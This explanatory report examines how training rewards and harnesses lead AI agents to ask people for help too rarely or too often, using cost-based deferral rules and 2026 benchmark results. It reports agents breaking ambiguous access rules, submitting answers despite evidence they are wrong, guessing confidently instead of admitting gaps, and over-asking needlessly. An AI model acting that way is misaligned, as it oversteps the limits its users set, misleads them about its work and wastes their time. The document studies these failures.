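# Training incentives that make AI agents ask for help too rarely or too often

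## What escalation is, and when it pays

An AI agent escalates when it stops to ask a person for information, a decision or permission instead of acting alone. Agents face this choice constantly because they now do long tasks without anyone watching each step, and instructions rarely cover everything that comes up. An agent that never escalates has to guess whenever its instructions fall short, while one that escalates at every doubt hands back the work the person wanted to delegate. Training pushes agents towards both errors, and to see how, we need a standard for how much an agent should ask.

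An agent of this kind is a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time, running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, the result comes back as text, and the model writes the next command. A tool might search files, query a database or send an email. An agent may also have a tool for asking a person a question, such as AskUserQuestion in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a similar tool, ask_human(), which takes a question as text and returns text. A second language model answers in place of a human, comparing the question with a list of gaps that annotators have planted in the task. If the question asks about one of them, the tool returns the missing fact; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

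Asking a person is mechanically one more tool call. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every other tool call therefore contains a decision not to ask.

Suppose a company tells its agent to "delete the old customer records" without saying what "old" means, and deletion is permanent. The agent can first search the company's files for a retention policy, which might settle the question without taking up anyone's time. If it finds nothing, it must either pick a meaning and run the command or ask a person. Trinh and colleagues use the term "selective escalation" for the skill of recognising, in the middle of a task, that exploration and inference can't fill a gap and that the agent has to ask someone who knows more.

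### The two kinds of training

A language model first learns to predict text, and then learns from examples to write replies. Two further training stages shape its behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes both in detail.

The older of the two is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies. They adjust it until it scores the chosen replies higher than the rejected ones, then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often. Whenever one reply in a pair is a question and the other is an attempt at the task, the rater's choice counts for or against asking, even though no one sets an explicit penalty for questions.

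The newer stage replaces the learned score with a check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the usual examples: a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or unit tests that run the model's code. The model gets a reward only if the final result passes. When nothing else affects the reward, it is called a completion reward, and much agent training uses rewards of this sort. It is hard to say how much the leading companies use them, since they do not publish their full training recipes, but Lambert reports that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing that goes into frontier models.

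To turn rewards into changes in the model, many published projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. Each attempt gets a reward r. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread:

advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

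*COPO* (2025) explains that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. In a practice version of the records task, a check confirms that the right records are gone. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58.

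The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt. If one of the two successful attempts asked what "old" meant and the other guessed correctly, the question and the guess both receive +1.73. When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, including when to ask. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies both problems as weaknesses of GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward.

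### Clarification, approval, deferral and abstention

When the agent turns to a person about the customer records, it can want quite different things from them.

An agent asked to delete old records may need to ask, "Does 'old' mean no orders in the past year, or closed accounts?" This is a clarification request. The answer supplies a missing fact, and the agent still does the deleting. If the agent has already settled on a meaning and written the command, it may instead want permission to run it: "This will permanently remove 41,000 records. Shall I go ahead?" This is an approval request. The agent already knows how to take the action, so a yes makes it no more able to finish the task. A reward for completing the task can therefore favour clarification while giving the agent no reason to seek approval.

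In deferral, the agent goes further and hands the decision itself to the records manager, who works out which customers to delete. In abstention, the agent declines to delete anything and nobody takes over. Machine learning researchers have long distinguished the two. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) explains that a classifier with a "reject option" only refuses to label an input, whereas learning to defer trains a model together with a rule for sending refused inputs to an expert. The difference matters in practice because the value of deferring depends on how good the expert is, and abstention has no expert.

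Real messages do not always fit into just one category. An agent that writes "I plan to delete everyone without an order since 2019, all right?" is asking for approval, but the reply may also correct its interpretation of "old".

An agent under-escalates when it acts alone but asking would have been better, and over-escalates when it asks but acting alone would have been better, once all the benefits and drawbacks are counted. The ask rate, the share of tasks in which an agent asks at least one question, is not enough to judge whether the agent is behaving well. A rate of 40% is far too low if most instructions have dangerous gaps, and far too high if the agent could have found nearly all the answers in the files. An agent can also make both errors in one task, by asking which format the log file should have and then guessing what the user meant by "old". Trinh and colleagues treat the two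 errors as equally real failures, and note that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

### When to hand a decision over

A short rule based on cost can determine when an agent should defer to a person. Let p be the chance that the agent's own choice is right, c the cost of the person's time, and w the cost of a mistake. The rule assumes that a correct action costs nothing and, for now, that the person is always right.

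If the agent hands over, the cost is c for certain. If it acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p)w. Handing over is cheaper when

c < (1 − p)w, that is, when p < 1 − c/w.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if an agent estimates p accurately, 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. The reasoning is the same as for Chow's rule, the classical criterion for when a classifier should refuse to label an input.

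Suppose c = 5 and w = 100, in any common unit. The threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. An agent that is 90% likely to have the right idea of "old" should hand the decision over, because acting has an expected loss of 10, compared with 5 for the person's time. If the database keeps a copy of everything for a month, a wrong deletion takes only a little work to undo, and w falls to 10. The threshold drops to 0.5, so the same agent, still 90% likely to be right, should go ahead, since acting now has an expected loss of 1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to w. If w is less than c, the threshold is below zero and the agent should always act.

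People make mistakes too. The employee who receives the question may not know which records the law obliges the company to keep. If the helper is right with probability q, handing over costs c + (1 − q)w, and the same comparison gives

hand over when p < q − c/w.

With q = 0.97, the threshold for the permanent deletion falls from 0.95 to 0.92. With q = 0.9, it falls to 0.85, so an agent that is 90% likely to be right should now proceed. Shaikh derives this formula for a small model that passes work to a larger one. The algebra is the same if the helper is a person, though a person's q is harder to measure.

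Shaikh's analysis also covers timing. An agent partway through a task can act, hand over, or keep working to learn more, though each further step uses resources. Shaikh proves that further work leaves the agent's confidence unchanged on average, but it can still improve the decision. Another ten minutes in the company's files may raise the agent's confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 or lower it to 0.6, and either result makes the choice easier. An agent that can still gather evidence with little effort should therefore be slower to hand over than one that has to decide immediately. For the customer records, this holds only until they are deleted.

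The agent has only an estimate of p, which may be wrong, rather than the true value assumed so far. Suppose the estimate is too high by a constant μ. The agent then hands over when p + μ < 1 − c/w, which means when p < 1 − c/w − μ. Overconfidence of 0.10 therefore lowers the effective threshold from 0.95 to 0.85. An agent with a true chance of 0.87 estimates 0.97 and deletes the records, at an expected cost of 13, when handing over would have cost 5. Underconfidence raises the threshold. At μ = −0.03, an agent that is right 97% of the time estimates 94% and hands over, at a cost of 5, when acting would have had an expected cost of 3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive this shift and show that expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. They found overconfidence in 201 of 304 pairings of model and test condition.

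Asking for help needlessly can waste at most c, which is 5 here, while acting wrongly can waste up to w − c, which is 95. For a single permanent deletion, it is therefore much safer to err towards asking. This argument weakens quickly over a long task, because an agent that asks at each of 200 harmless steps uses up 1,000 units of somebody's time. With the backup in place, w is 10, so neither error can waste more than 5.

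### When a question is worth asking

A clarification request leaves the task with the agent, so its value lies in how much better the agent does with the answer than without it. Take the simplest training reward: 1 for success, 0 for failure, minus a price λ for each question. Let p₀ be the chance of success if the agent acts now, and p₁ the chance after it has heard an answer, averaged over the answers it might get. Acting now brings an expected reward of p₀. Asking brings p₁ − λ. So the agent should ask only if

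p₁ − p₀ > λ.

A question is worth asking only if the answer raises the chance of success by more than λ, the penalty for asking. Suppose the agent sees three possible meanings of "old": no orders in the past year (probability 0.5), closed accounts (0.3), and past a seven-year retention limit (0.2). Suppose also that it always succeeds if it acts on the right meaning. Its best guess gives p₀ = 0.5. Asking which meaning the company intends gives p₁ = 1, a gain of 0.5. Asking "Do you mean closed accounts?" gives an overall chance of 0.8, a gain of 0.3, because the agent still has to guess between the other two meanings if the answer is no. At λ = 0.4, only the open question is worth asking. A question about the format of the log file wouldn't raise the chance of success, so it isn't worth asking at any penalty above zero.

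Uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether an agent should ask. The agent may be very unsure which of two meanings the company has in mind, but if both pick out the same customers, the answer won't change what it does. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have studied the value of information, which is how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it simulates the possible answers, updates the probabilities after each one, and works out how good its best action would then be. It asks the question with the largest gain over acting now, after subtracting a fixed penalty per question, and stops asking when no question has a positive net gain.

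Unlike the 0-or-1 reward, their version lets different tasks be worth different amounts. In one experiment, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05, so a question about the animal had to raise the chance of success by five percentage points to be worth asking, while a question about the patient had to raise it by only half a percentage point. Their agent therefore kept questioning the patient for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone had stopped.

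How well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the estimates that go into it. With accurate probabilities, an agent that followed it would do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. Yet in the same mixed game of animals and diagnoses, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, the rule scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. At penalties from 0.01 to 0.05, it beat every alternative that Dong and colleagues tuned for comparison. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help, an error that does little harm when the penalty is small.

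Whether asking is better than acting now also depends on what happens after the action. Many methods don't consider this, but *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility that the user sees the result and corrects it. If the correction is easy, acting can show the agent what the user wants, and asking first may add nothing. For example, an agent may not need to ask before moving the customers it takes to be old into an archive folder, if it reports what it did and the user can move them back. It has more reason to ask before deleting them permanently, because the user could not undo the mistake.

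### Real cost and training price

Both c and λ represent the burden of asking for help, but they need not be equal. Here c is the actual burden on a person, while λ is the penalty that developers write into a reward function. During training, there is often no person to burden, because the agent's questions go to a simulated user, which is a language model or script like the one behind ask_human().

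The burden of a question is hard to measure. It includes the time the person takes to read and answer it, the delay while the agent waits, and the effort of returning to whatever the person was doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites studies of office work and computer use by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) and by Mark and colleagues (2008), which found that the harm from an interruption depends on when it comes and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question that would take half a minute to resolve at nine in the morning can delay the work overnight if the agent asks it at six in the evening. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that this is a first approximation to the load on a real user.

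The penalty for asking a question is simpler to set, because somebody chooses it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe that methods that train a model to ask typically treat the burden on the user as fixed. Their own method involves no training, and the agent weighs that burden each time it decides whether to ask. But they too had to choose penalties, and their choice varied with the purpose. For an experiment on household tasks, they set the penalty at 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying all of a user's preferences earns 1, because the methods they were comparing against ignored the burden on the user. A question was therefore worth asking if it improved the result by a twentieth of a percentage point. In another experiment, they based the penalty on message length. It was zero for messages within a word budget, then rose to 1 as the message reached twice the budget.

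What should λ be, if training is to produce the behaviour that real costs justify? With real costs, acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p₀)w, and asking first costs c + (1 − p₁)w. Asking is better when

p₁ − p₀ > c/w.

Comparing this with the training rule gives λ = c/w. (If the answer makes success certain, p₁ is 1 and the condition becomes the deferral rule again.) The right λ therefore depends on both the person's time and the harm a failure would do. The harm is easy to overlook, because a reward of 0 for every failure makes no distinction between losing a customer database and misspelling a file name.

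If the training penalty for asking, λ, is too high, the agent asks too rarely. With λ = 0.2, an agent that is 85% sure what "old" means would gain 0.15 in expected reward from an answer that made it certain, but the penalty for asking is 0.2, so it learns to delete without asking. With c = 5 and w = 100, the question would have taken 5 units of a person's time and prevented an expected loss of 15. If λ is too low, the agent asks too often. With λ = 0.01 and a backup in place, an agent that is already 90% sure gains 0.1 in expected reward from asking and is penalized only 0.01, so it learns to take 5 units of a person's time to prevent an expected loss of 1.

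A single fixed λ also can't suit both versions of the task, because the permanent deletion calls for λ = 0.05 and the deletion with a backup calls for λ = 0.5. Unless the reward differs between the two, an agent trained with either value will ask too often about the deletion with a backup or too rarely about the permanent one.

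## How often current agents ask, and how well

To judge whether an agent asks at the right times, researchers need to know which tasks called for a question, and nobody records this in ordinary use. Most measurements therefore come from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks. The designers remove or blur part of the instructions, so they know exactly what the agent is missing. The most detailed benchmark is HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026.

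### Tasks with planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench from 300 tasks that strong models could already do. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent fixes bugs in real software projects. The other half come from BIRD, where it translates English questions into SQL, the standard database query language. Annotators then added 1,131 blockers, three to five per task. In 42% of them, a necessary value is missing, as in a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". In 36%, the request can reasonably be read in several ways, as when it doesn't specify which countries count as the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as in a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south of the state.

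A blocker had to be something the agent could neither guess nor look up. Trinh and colleagues ruled out common defaults, such as retrying three times, because an experienced programmer would guess them. They also required that the reference models pass each task no more than 5% of the time without ask_human(), and that at least one model pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

Agents discover most of the gaps only after they start work. The word "quick" seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of it. To test this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with ask_human() but without access to the databases. Its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

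The language model behind ask_human() rejects questions that are too broad and matches each question with at most one blocker, even if the question covers two. It recognised 91% of the questions that human annotators judged valid and rejected the rest.

### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions on precision, the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall, the share of the blockers that it asks about. Their main measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

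Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which address a different blocker each. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, so using the harmonic mean makes it much harder to score well by asking about everything.

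Ask-F1 doesn't account for the burden of a question or the harm of a mistake, so it can give the same score to agents that behave very differently. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks two questions, both on target, has 100% precision and 50% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. An agent that asks eight questions and covers all four blockers has 50% precision and 100% recall, which also gives 67%. Only the second agent can pass the task, because passing requires an answer to every blocker. Whether the user would prefer it depends on how much the four wasted questions matter to them.

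### Results in April 2026

The table gives the results for the four models in Trinh and colleagues' main experiment. Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if any attempt succeeded (pass@3).

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
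| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

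Even the best result, Claude Opus 4.6 on databases, is a fall from 90.7% to 39.3%. GPT-5.4 went from 67.3% to 1.3% on software.

Part of the collapse comes from having to catch every blocker in a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of catching each of four independent blockers, it catches all four in only 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it succeeds at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result on database tasks. The same agent would fail far fewer tasks if each had only one blocker.

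No model asked about more than 36.2% of the blockers in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned general engineering practice so well that they fill gaps with common patterns without asking, whereas they can more easily recognise when a business term in a database is undefined.

### How the models fail

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error, and the three companies' models went wrong in different ways.

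OpenAI's GPT models asked the fewest questions, between 1.0 and 1.8 per task, although the tasks contained nearly four blockers on average. The models mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief without questioning it. In one database task, GPT-5.4 had notes stating that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the production database, but it built its query on that column anyway. In another, the user wanted mentorship badges, but the agent searched for badges of any kind. Access to ask_human() barely changed this pattern, because the models did not notice that they had anything to ask about.

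Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 to 4.7 questions per task, but on software tasks only about a quarter of them addressed a blocker. In 9 of the 20 database runs where it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, sometimes after reasoning that the task was impossible. Those runs had no ask_human() tool, but with the tool the figure was still 8 out of 20. These samples are too small for precise rates, but they show that noticing a problem did not reliably lead Claude to resolve it by asking.

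Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task and found 59.2% of the blockers, but many of its questions were poorly aimed. It asked only 2.7 per software task. Access to a person largely stopped it from stalling. Among its failures with tools on the database tasks, runs in which it never made the decisive call fell from 28 out of 50 to 3 out of 17. In most of the remaining failures, it made a call with the wrong content.

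Trinh and colleagues' own results cast some doubt on their view that these patterns are stable properties of each model family. Gemini asked more than twice as many questions on one kind of task as on the other. In their fuller ranking, GPT-5.5 asked about 55% of the software blockers, twice GPT-5.4's share. A habit that changes this much between neighbouring versions probably depends on details of training that the developer can alter.

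### Models of autumn 2026

Scores on Trinh and colleagues' benchmark have risen a great deal since April. On 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public leaderboard with 79.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.0% and Gemini 4 Carbon 50.3%. The leaderboard did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

The leaderboard does not specify its measure, though its scores for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 are within a point of their combined pass@3 in the April results. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scores 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, with no explanation for the difference. It is safer to compare entries within the leaderboard, where the best Claude score has risen from 38.3% with Opus 4.6 to 77.3%.

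Better programming can't explain most of the newer models' improvement. GPT-5.4 already passed 86.0% of the database tasks and 67.3% of the software tasks when it had all the information, yet its leaderboard score is 9.7%. The newer models must be getting many more of the missing answers. Some developers may have trained on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public. Such training does work. Scale AI rewarded a small model for well-aimed questions and reports that its Ask-F1 on database tasks rose by 28 points. Pass rates also don't show whether the new models ask better questions or just more of them.

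Gemini 4 Argon scored 62.0% when it had to identify missing information itself. It scored 99.2% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully specified software tasks, in results that Scale Labs showed on 22 October 2026. Because the tasks are different, the 37-point difference is only a rough guide to how much its score drops when it has to work out what is missing.

### Too many questions or too few?

The GPT models of spring 2026 looked far too reluctant to ask for help in HiL-Bench. Two months earlier, a different benchmark from Scale AI had flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too often.

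To build the benchmark in *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model delete one or two pieces of information from complete instructions. This produced 285 incomplete tasks in three settings: using online tools (MCP-Atlas), office work at a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro). They then ran agents on each task to find out whether the deletion mattered. They classed the gap as critical if every attempt failed and as benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. Tasks with mixed outcomes formed a third class.

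The models differed enormously in how often they asked at least one question (Pu and colleagues did not report Claude Opus 4.5 on software repair):

| Model | Online tools | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

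A language model then judged the runs that contained questions. It flagged 38% of GPT-5.2's for over-clarifying and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's for under-clarifying. Gemini 3 Flash's under-clarifying rate was only somewhat higher than the 21% for GPT-5.2 and the 25% for each Claude model. However, these figures exclude Gemini 3 Flash's software repair runs, because it asked no questions in them.

The ask rates are better evidence. Of the 100 online-tool tasks, 20 had benign gaps, which agents could usually handle without an answer. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of all runs on the 100 tasks, so it must have asked in at least 85% of the runs on those 20. On software repair, however, its questions raised its pass rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom asked, stayed at 79%. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on how much of a burden an interruption is, which Pu and colleagues left for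 future work.

GPT models ask too much in one benchmark and too little in HiL-Bench, though they ask about the same number of questions in both. When GPT-5.2 asked at all in the first benchmark, it asked between 1.2 and 1.8 questions per run, and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 or 1.8 per task in HiL-Bench. The difference in model versions may be part of the explanation, but that number of questions is also plenty for the one or two gaps in the first benchmark's instructions, some of them harmless, and far too few for the four hidden gaps in HiL-Bench.

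A single sentence in the instructions can also change how often an agent asks. In 300 runs with online tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It chose fairly sensibly which questions to drop, asking least when the user was busy and the missing information was benign. Still, answers raised its average score for partial progress by only 16.7 points with the busy user, compared with 25.6 points with the waiting user.

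### Questions that come late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026, used tasks from LHAW to study when agents ask. In 100 sessions of office work per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models ranked in the same order on Pu and colleagues' office tasks but asked more often, at rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. The 2026 sessions covered only seven base tasks and used a different set-up, and these differences were evidently enough to cut Claude's rate by more than two thirds. The study labels GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but a rate of 52% can't establish that, because every task in the study had something missing.

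When the agents did ask, their first question came on average 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. The study tested whether that is too late by taking 84 incomplete tasks, turning off the agents' means of asking, and inserting the missing information at fixed points, across more than 6,000 runs. For online-tool tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work passed 78% of the time, nearly as often as agents with complete instructions (80%). The pass rate fell to 50% when they learned it after 30% of the work and 39% after 70%, no better than the rate for agents that never learned it (40%). Information about inputs, such as which file to use, lost its value more slowly.

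The detailed results do not support, as a general rule, the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On software repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through passed 71% of the time, compared with 46% without it. The steep decline for goals is also based on only 18 pairings of task and model. The free sessions all involved office work, where the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, so it is uncertain how much the agents lost by asking when they did.

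### Telling complete instructions from incomplete ones

Nearly all the tasks so far lacked some information, so an agent that always asked one question would do well on many of them but annoy users in practice. *AMBIG-SWE*, the earlier study by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), tested for this by mixing complete and incomplete tasks. They took 500 software problems that human reviewers had judged well described and had a language model write a vaguer summary of each. The agent received one version or the other at random. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, while in a strong prompt they told it that asking was critical to success.

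| Model | Asked about a complete task (neutral / strong) | Failed to ask about an incomplete task (neutral / strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 3% | 44% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 36% | 81% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 6% | 97% / 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% / 4% | 31% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 93% | 57% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Stronger encouragement to ask made Llama ask about almost every task, whether or not the instructions were complete. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Under the cost rule for deferral, a prompt can move the threshold at which a model asks without making its estimate of its own chances more accurate. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reduced both unnecessary questions and missed ones, which requires telling complete tasks from incomplete ones.

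These models are long out of date, and the test could understate how often careful ones asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code before asking could be recorded as not asking. In a separate experiment, they instructed the agents to ask. Every model improved, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the pass rate it had with complete descriptions. Most of these agents could therefore make good use of answers, but would seldom have asked for them without the instruction.

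### The software around the model

A model works inside a harness, the program that assembles its instructions, runs its tools and passes back the results. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the harness matters. It used 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all.

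On the incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs. With the same five models, the other three harnesses, Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw, averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. The choice of harness affected how often agents asked more than the choice of model did, mostly because of NullClaw.

In a follow-up to HiL-Bench, Scale Labs tested commercial coding products and found that improved instructions raised the pass@3 of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%. Similar tuning raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. This also suggests that what looks like a model's poor judgement can partly result from how its product is set up, though how much varies greatly between products.

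Huang and colleagues also found that agents rarely ask when the constraints are unclear. With complete instructions, agents stayed within the rules in 98.7% of runs. When the scope of a restriction was ambiguous, that fell to 46.6%, though they finished the work almost as often. Unlike an unclear goal, an unclear rule about which files an agent may open doesn't get in the way of the work, so nothing forces the agent to stop. When the rule was missing altogether, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, but no run both finished the task and obeyed the rule. This last result is weaker evidence about judgement, because an agent may have no sign that an unstated rule exists.

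Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints.

### What planted gaps and simulated users leave untested

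Every task in HiL-Bench contains at least three blockers, so an agent could learn to expect several gaps in any set of instructions without lowering its score. That agent would keep interrupting a real user whose instructions were complete. Only Ambig-SWE and AM-Bench include tasks with complete instructions, and only Ambig-SWE reports how often agents ask about them.

The planted gaps are also more clear-cut than those in real work. A HiL-Bench blocker has one correct answer, and the agent cannot succeed without it. At work, many gaps matter only a little, and the person often has no settled preference until asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their generated summaries with real vague reports and found that the real ones contain more code, error messages, links and unfinished thoughts. An agent can sometimes work out the answer from these details.

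Simulated users are easier to ask than real people. They reply at once, know the answers, and never lose patience, so an agent is never delayed or misled by asking. But they can be less helpful when a message is broad or asks more than one thing. A records manager who received the message "What counts as old, and is there anything else I should know?" would probably answer both questions. In HiL-Bench, the tool would resolve at most one blocker and might reject the message as too broad.

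Apart from AM-Bench's access rules, these tests cover only requests for clarification, not requests for approval. They also score all failures equally, regardless of how much harm each would do in practice.

### Questions in real use

Data from actual users avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and Anthropic later added that interruptions rise only slightly as tasks get harder.

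Claude also classified the reasons for stopping. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, which is closer to deferral than to clarification. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get missing passwords or access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%. The planted-gap benchmarks are mainly relevant to the 13% of stops that clarified a request.

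Anthropic takes the rise with complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts, may affect the figures. Claude also seems to miss some questions it should ask. The most common reason people interrupted it, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude could presumably have asked for.

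These findings are compatible with the benchmarks, where agents seldom asked when they should have, because the two kinds of study use different comparisons. Benchmarks compare the number of questions an agent asks with the number of gaps, while Anthropic compared it with the number of interruptions. People interrupt for only a fraction of the gaps, because they can't correct a silent guess until they notice it. New users of Claude Code interrupted in only about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

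Claude can ask questions more often than people interrupt it and still miss most of the gaps worth asking about. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 1,000 turns contain such a gap. Claude asks a question in 80 turns, and people interrupt in 50. If only 30 of Claude's questions concern one of the gaps, it has missed 70 gaps and asked 50 needless questions.

The increase with complexity can be read the same way. Suppose Claude asks 4 questions per 100 turns on simple work and 8 on complex work, while the number of gaps rises from 5 to 20. Claude would be asking twice as often, but even if every question addressed a different gap, the share it caught would fall from 80% to 40%.

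## Why rewards for finished tasks teach agents not to ask

A completion reward teaches an agent to ask only when asking makes it more likely to pass the task. Often asking can't help, because the instructions already contain everything the agent needs or because nobody is there to reply. Experiments on mathematics problems show that models trained only on solvable tasks become less willing to admit that something is missing. There is less direct evidence that such training makes agents ask fewer questions. Another suspected cause is that people comparing two replies may prefer one that answers over one that asks a question, but the evidence for this is weaker still.

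### Full marks for a lucky guess

Suppose an agent attempts the customer-records task twice and deletes the same records each time. In the first attempt, it found the company's retention policy and followed it, while in the second it guessed what "old" meant. Both attempts score 1 because the check covers only the database. If the agent instead stops to report that "old" is undefined, it leaves the database unchanged and scores 0, the same score it would get for deleting the wrong customers' records.

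Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading of this kind is a main reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing still has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always scores zero.

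Under a pass-or-fail grader, a guess with probability p of passing has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to such a grader, whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept. Asking for clarification also scores 0 if the grader treats the request as the final reply.

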